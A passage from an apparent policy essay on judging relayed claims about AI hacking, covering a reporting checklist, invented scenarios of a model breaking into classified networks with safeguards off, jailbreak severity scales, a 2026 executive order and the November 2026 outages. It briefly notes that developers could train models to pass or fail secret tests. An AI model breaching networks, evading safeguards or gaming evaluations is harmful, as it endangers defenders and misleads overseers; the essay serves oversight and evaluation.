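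| Who could check | NSA, Anthropic | Pentagon, and the public 20 years later | Amazon, Anthropic, officials, one outsider | The institute, OpenAI | Anthropic, victims in part | The service handling him | US agencies, once they had photographs |

Readers can't judge a claim only by how many people relayed it. Curveball's story went through the most intermediaries and was false. The Zero Energy result reached readers directly, with most of its conditions included. But Anthropic also reported the spying campaign directly, from its own records, and never explained what it had counted when it put the AI's share of the work at 80 to 90%. The Fable finding reached the Commerce Department through Amazon's chief executive and the treasury secretary, yet it came from a real paper.

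When people retell claims about AI hacking, they tend to leave out the access the AI started with, the help it got from humans, and the baseline for comparison. These details usually make a feat sound less impressive, which may be why people omit them. They keep the verb that describes what the AI did, but often make it stronger.

In several of these cases, someone could have checked the key fact within days. The CIA could have asked for the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. Officials could have repeated Amazon's tests on other companies' models, though none has publicly said they did. The Soviet cases are different, because no American could visit a missile site or the laboratory in Sverdlovsk.

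Secrecy, alarm and self-interest were poor signs of falsehood in these cases. Eligible Receiver had all three, and its central finding about military networks was right. American accusations about Soviet germ weapons understated the program. A better sign of whether a claim was true was whether evidence of another kind came from people who had not made the claim, such as radioactive dust, satellite photographs or break-ins by two young hackers in California. No such evidence ever appeared for Curveball's claims. Seven famous cases are too few to establish a rule.

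### The facts a report should state

A report that an AI has hacked something should state:

1. who watched it happen, what records they kept, and who passed the result on
2. which model it was, and whether its safeguards were on
3. what access and information the AI had at the outset
4. what people did to help it
5. how long it took and how many attempts it made, counting the failures
6. whether the target was a live network, a copy or only source code, and who was defending it
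7. whether the AI found a flaw, built a working exploit or reached its goal
8. what other models, ordinary tools or skilled people achieve against the same target
9. how probable the speaker thinks the claim is, on what basis, and who disagrees

A senator could state the third, seventh and eighth items in two sentences. These three deserve priority when time is short, because a change in any one of them can change what a government should do.

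### Three ways to complete Warner's sentence

Here are three statements that Warner might have made instead. Every detail in them is invented.

The first version reads, "In April, four NSA engineers gave Mythos Preview, with its safeguards off, the source code of 12 programs that run on almost all of our classified systems. The model reported 50 possible flaws in a single six-hour pass, and the engineers confirmed 31. Nobody has tried to exploit them. An older public model, given the same code and time, found 24 of the 31. I have read the engineers' report, and no one disputes it."

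The agencies should repair the programs, starting with the 24 flaws that an older model can also find, and pay for more searches of this kind. They should also guard the source code more closely, since a spy who stole it could run the same search. Restricting Mythos would achieve little, because most of the danger comes from models that people already have.

Version two reads, "In May, an NSA team put Mythos Preview on copies of five classified networks. The team turned off the model's safeguards and gave it one ordinary employee's login and no further help. It made ten attempts on each copy and reached the most sensitive files in 22 of the 50, usually within seven hours, succeeding at least once on four of the five copies. The staff who guard the real networks defended the copies and stopped 20 of the other 28 attempts. The NSA's best human team needed three weeks with the same login, and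 no other model succeeded. The testing team's leader briefed me, and she is highly confident in the result because she has the logs."

This calls for dividing the networks into sealed parts, watching for stolen logins and checking on employees. With defenders watching, an attacker can't count on getting ten attempts, so the chance of success is closer to 44% than to 100%. A temporary limit on who may use Mythos is reasonable here, because no other model could complete the task.

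*Version three* reads: "On 3 June, Mythos 5, with its safeguards off, started on the public internet with no login, no information about its targets and no human help. It attacked ten live classified networks and reached secret files on nine, each at the first attempt and within 14 hours. The security teams on duty noticed nothing. Three other leading models failed, and so did our own red team last year. Two agencies have independently checked the logs and agree."

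That would be an emergency. The government should disconnect the networks, search them for earlier intruders, restrict the model the same day and warn its allies. It should also tell other developers what to look for, since their next models might do the same.

A hurried speaker could shorten the second or third version to Warner's words. Starting from the first version, the speaker would have to make just one mistake, confusing finding flaws with breaking in.

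### What existing standards ask for

Several groups have written standards that cover parts of this list. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a checklist for the reports AI developers publish on chemical and biological tests. Its eight authors, most of them at research organisations such as METR, SecureBio and GovAI, consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under the checklist, a report should state which threat a test concerns, how the testers built and graded it, which model version they used, how many times they ran the test, how people did on the same questions, and what the developer concludes. It should also state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong.

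STREAM grades the reporting of a test rather than its quality, so a developer could score well by fully describing a poor test. STREAM predicts that extending it to hacking would be fairly easy. The extension would need questions about the attacker's starting position and the target's defences, which matter little when a model answers questions about viruses.

Software security already has a standard way to record an attacker's starting position. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, grades the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. In version 4.0, published in 2023, an analyst records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, only from a neighbouring network, only from the machine itself or only with physical access. The analyst also records whether the attacker needs no account, an ordinary one or an administrator's.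 Those two entries would have removed much of the confusion about Mythos and the classified systems. But because CVSS describes flaws rather than attacks, it has no field for hours spent, failed attempts or who did the work.

Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks after Fable's return, having worked on it with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale scores a technique on four axes:

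- capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many kinds of attack it works for
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it

The assessor adds the scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor may raise the final level, for instance if the technique has exposed a severe new flaw in widely used software, but may not lower it.

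If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets the lowest level. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been serious. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same behaviour scores zero.

The scale therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which was the point in dispute in June. If Anthropic was right that older models could do everything Fable did for Amazon's researchers, the researchers' technique would probably be a CJS-0. Officials who thought it gave access to Mythos's full abilities would have scored it far higher. Both sides would at least have known which number they disagreed about. A company benefits from low scores for jailbreaks of its own models, so someone else should do the scoring.

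A few days earlier, CNAS had suggested a rival test for government specialists to apply. Two of its four axes, universality and diffusion, resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability, and a third, "unlocks", covers how dangerous the released material is. The fourth, depth, has no counterpart on Anthropic's scale. It measures whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a long conversation or hours of independent work by the AI. This matters a good deal in hacking, because a 32-step attack can't be completed in a single exchange.

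| Fact about the claim | STREAM | CVSS | Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who saw it and who passed it on | No | No | No |
| Starting access | Only within a general threat model | Yes | No |
| Human help | In part | No | Yes |
| Number of attempts | Yes | No | No |
| Defences | No | In part | No |
| Baseline | Yes | No | Yes |

None of the three includes a question about who passed the claim on, because each is meant to be filled in by someone who has the evidence, which a senator quoting a general does not have.

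The fourth standard is about sharing the evidence. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and two colleagues, all at the University of Oxford, argue that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, should make researchers list every safety claim in a paper along with the material needed to check it. They complain of an "evidential inversion", in which the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. They cite Anthropic's Mythos Preview as an example. The company published a technical report and a risk report, and outsiders ran their own tests, but key sections of the risk report were blacked out and outsiders could not repeat the company's own evaluations.

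Their rules would cover any paper that reports a test of autonomous hacking, whatever it found. A conference can reject a paper, but it has no control over a press release or a hearing. The developers' own safety policies do little to fill this gap. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Phrases such as "may consider" made it hard for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

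### When the details are secret

Officials can rightly object to publishing some of these facts about classified networks, because a list of the systems that failed or of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. But saying that the AI began with an employee's login would reveal almost nothing, since foreign intelligence services already try to steal logins.

An unclassified summary could therefore answer most of the nine questions without naming a system. But the agency decides what to leave out, and readers of the public white paper on Iraq could not tell that a caveat about chemical weapons was missing. As a safeguard, an official from a dissenting agency could compare the summary with the classified original before publication.

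A *classified annex*, which Warner and his colleagues asked for in August, would give members of Congress the details. It might have helped in 1958, when Eisenhower could not tell Senator Symington about the spy plane that supported the lower missile count. But members can't repeat what they read in an annex, so the public would still have to trust them. Members also need staff who can tell a found flaw from a working exploit. One official said that even Warner, who sits on the Intelligence Committee, had misunderstood.

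*Cleared outside reviewers* can supply that expertise. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure. Evidence that is safe to release is made public and can support a claim at full strength. Sensitive evidence goes to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and the public gets a summary of the methods, the reasons for each redaction and what the reviewers examined. If even confidential review is impossible, the claim may appear only as context and may not support a decision to release a model. McCaslin and colleagues similarly suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body and include its statement in their reports.

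The choice of reviewers matters. Anthropic picked the only outside expert who described Amazon's paper, and a government could just as easily pick people who share its assumptions. It would be better if each side in a dispute named some of the reviewers, and if the reviewers could publish that they disagree, even if they can't publish why.

Testers can also *repeat the test on a public range*. Warner's sentence contained two claims, that Mythos is very good at breaking into networks and that the government's secret networks are easy to break into. Only the second requires secret information to check. Anyone with a copy of the model and a realistic range can test the first, which is what matters for deciding who may use the model. However, developers may train their models on a public range, deliberately or not, and its designers have to guess what a secret network looks like. Zero Energy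 comes close to what is needed, but outsiders would need both the range and a version of the model without safeguards to repeat that test.

A repeat test is therefore the most useful of the four for a decision about a model, and it leaves officials the least excuse for saying nothing. Outsiders will have to depend on reviewers when the decision is about the networks themselves.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

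President Trump's order of 2 June, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gives the US government a way to obtain first-hand evidence. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order rules out using this process as a compulsory licence. It also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

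Warner objected to the voluntary design the next day. According to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), he called the order a "watered-down" version of a draft he had seen. Bessent replied that the only change had shortened the clearinghouse's deadline from 90 days to 30. Outsiders can't tell who was right without seeing the draft.

In July, the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the process would miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the NSA set its criteria too narrowly, or the review was too short. The order did not define a covered frontier model and provided no new money.

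The administration has since revealed very little about its AI framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials met the 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still secret in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). That month, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and complaints that they had given few details of how they test models. In mid-October, Conner (2026) could still not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered or whether developers might share them with other governments. His title calls it a "de facto" licensing system, although the order disclaims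 licensing.

Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass or fail. It is harder to see why the list of covered models, or the rules for choosing them, should also be secret. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not require them to publish anything. An official who quotes a result from this process will have a much better source than Warner had, but the public will be no more able to check the claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes a similar complaint, contrasting "institutional faith" with verifiable evidence.

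The NSA sets the threshold, uses the models and defends some of the networks on which it might try them. These roles give it excellent evidence and a reason to be selective about what it reveals. It could partly answer the complaint by stating publicly which models it had tested, by what method and with what general result.

### Acting before the proof arrives

A demand for nine facts can sound like a demand to wait, and waiting can be dangerous. If Mythos really had entered live classified networks from outside, a month spent on paperwork would have been a gift to every hostile state with a similar model. The difficulty disappears for some decisions once their costs are clear. A simple rule is to act when

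probability that the claim is true × avoidable loss > cost of acting

Suppose acting in time would cause a loss of 1 but avoid a loss of 20, measured in the same unit. The threshold is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Only the avoidable part of the larger loss counts, so if the precaution would prevent just half of it, the threshold rises to 1 ÷ 10, or 10%.

Even a badly garbled report can justify a precaution when the threshold is this low. In the invented example of a message that passes through four relays, a listener who began at 10% ended at 21%, well above a 5% threshold. A sceptic who began at 2% would end just under 5% and could reasonably hold off. So a network manager who heard Warner's remark in June had good reason to check for stolen logins that afternoon.

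Expensive steps are another matter. Suppose that banning the model for good costs 9, because defenders lose a useful tool. The threshold is then 9 ÷ 20, or 45%. Now suppose that the government can instead suspend the model for two weeks at a cost of 1, test the claim, and pay the other 8 for a permanent ban only if the claim proves true. If the claim is true, the government pays 9 and avoids 20, a gain of 11. If it is false, the government loses 1. The suspension is worthwhile when

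11p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/12, or about 8%

Being able to reverse the decision cuts the required probability from 45% to 8%. The calculation assumes that the test result is correct and that the government lifts the suspension if the claim proves false. Officials may be slow to admit a mistake, which is another argument for suspensions that lapse automatically. CNAS recommends matching the response to the severity of a jailbreak, starting with repairing the safeguard, then checking users' identities, and only then removal from public use.

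The rule also shows when overconfidence does harm. In Friedman's survey, statements that officials rated at 90% were true about 57% of the time. An official who is this overconfident will still be right to take a precaution that is justified at a 5% probability, but will be wrong to take an action that requires 70%.

However, the rule is easy to abuse, because anyone can justify almost any action by assuming a large enough loss. If the assumed loss is 1,000 times the harm of acting, the threshold is 0.1%, and few people can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. The size of the loss and the harm of acting, which in Iraq was a war, therefore need evidence as much as the probability does. Anyone applying the rule must also compare each step with less harmful alternatives, such as letting the UN inspectors finish their work in 2003.

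### The 2025 debate over evidence-based policy

Scholars had faced the same problem in 2025, when they debated how much evidence governments should require before regulating AI. In "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", published in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that policy should follow credible evidence and help produce it. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness from developers and protect outside researchers who examine AI systems. Bommasani is also a STREAM author.

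In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure, and that the AI industry influences much of the research. They point out that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies also called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose 15 goals for regulators, such as independent risk assessments and incident reporting, most of which would make more evidence available.

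The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) came out between them. Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for expert advice after vetoing an AI safety bill, and Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li led the work. The report favours evidence, but not only evidence of harm that has already happened. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. It recommends "trust but verify", with openness from developers, outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers. California later passed a law, SB-53, that requires large developers to publish their safety policies and sets fines of up to $1 million for each breach of those policies. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a breach remains unclear.

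Both camps want rules that make developers reveal what they know, but they differ over what a government should do while it lacks evidence. Casper and colleagues are right that a general demand for proof favours whoever holds the records, because a company can withhold its records and then complain that nobody has proved anything. Officials can also keep their evidence from the public, as they did with Warner's remark and the Fable order.

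The decision rule settles part of the argument. A duty to report tests places little burden on developers, so a government can impose it on weak evidence, and the reports improve the evidence for later decisions. A ban on a widely used model imposes a far greater burden and should require a much stronger case. The rule can't settle how to weigh an unprecedented harm, because nobody has good numbers for it. Casper and colleagues have the stronger position on that question, at least for steps a government can reverse.

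### The same standard for reassurance

In November 2026, American officials had to deny a capability claim rather than make one. Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email service failed around the world, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures at every US airport for more than four hours, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase caused delays at other banks, and the NSA's classified internal network went down. People suspected a foreign attack or a rogue AI.

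On 18 November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told a House committee that, "based on what we know today", the failures were not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack (Chiacu, Alper and Stone, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026). FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia saw "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity in any of the incidents (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026). Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he was "98 percent confident" that adversaries had not hacked the country's systems.

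Official denials can be as vague as official warnings. Clayton's denial, taken literally, would still be true if unconnected criminals had caused one of the failures. Raia also denied that possibility, so his claim is stronger. Neither man ruled out that AI played a part, and Clayton partly blamed the faster pace of patching and upgrades that advances in computing have brought. Warner also thought the evidence pointed to a rush to repair flaws that AI is exposing. "AI caused the outages" could therefore mean that an AI attacked the systems, or that engineers broke them while repairing flaws an AI had found.

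Mullin had also relayed a claim himself two days before the hearing, when he said on Fox News, "I believe that it's the SI", meaning superintelligence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Mullin floated superintelligence. The FAA is blaming the hardware*, reports that the theory came from an unnamed contact in the technology industry, who thought that programs able to write and repair their own code could overwhelm older systems. In the same interview Mullin expressed "98% certainty" that there was no cyberattack. He gave no basis for the figure then or at the hearing, and it is unclear whether it applied to each failure or to all of them together. If he was 98% sure about each of four independent failures, he should have been only about 92% sure that none was an attack.

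As with the failed searches for Iraq's mobile factories, the weight of "no evidence" depends on how likely the search was to find evidence if there was any. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, announced "zero evidence of anything nefarious, and zero evidence of anything AI-related" the day after the airports closed, and three days later his agency still had not found the root cause. If investigators had a 70% chance of finding traces of a real attack, finding none cuts a 10% chance of an attack to about 3%. If they had only a 20% chance, finding none cuts it only to about 8%. Raia's statement is stronger evidence than Bedford's because Raia's agents had worked on the incidents "from day one" and had had several days by the time he spoke.

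*Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) describes how the organisations gave very different amounts of detail about their own failures. In its preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a defect it had introduced in July, a surge in traffic, and nearly 14% of its capacity already being offline. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers stopped responding. Earlier tests had missed the bug partly because they focused on weaker hardware. A specialist can check an account this detailed for gaps, and Microsoft had little reason to invent its own mistake. The NSA issued only a brief statement about routine maintenance. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Clayton later linked the agency's outage to patching PHP, a common programming language for websites.

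The officials were probably right, because the failures had different apparent causes, the organisations had no common interest in a cover story, and nobody has produced evidence of an attack. But each organisation was explaining its own failure, and no federal agency had published an account that examined the failures together. Comparing the records would be the easiest way to catch an attacker who wanted several failures to look like accidents.

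The United States used to have a body that might have done this. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden created in 2021, examined serious incidents and published its findings, including a severe report on Microsoft in 2024. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacking, and had not replaced them. The board could not demand documents, and it might not have taken up the November outages, since none of its three completed reviews concerned an accidental failure.

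Under the decision rule, a joint review needs little justification because it is a small burden compared with another day without flights. It would be worthwhile even if the chance of an attack were only 3%, since it could also explain why so much broke in one week. On 17 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to create a national board for investigating cyber and AI incidents. Senator Ed Markey had proposed an independent board in September, with the power to demand evidence. If Congress does not pass the bills by 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.
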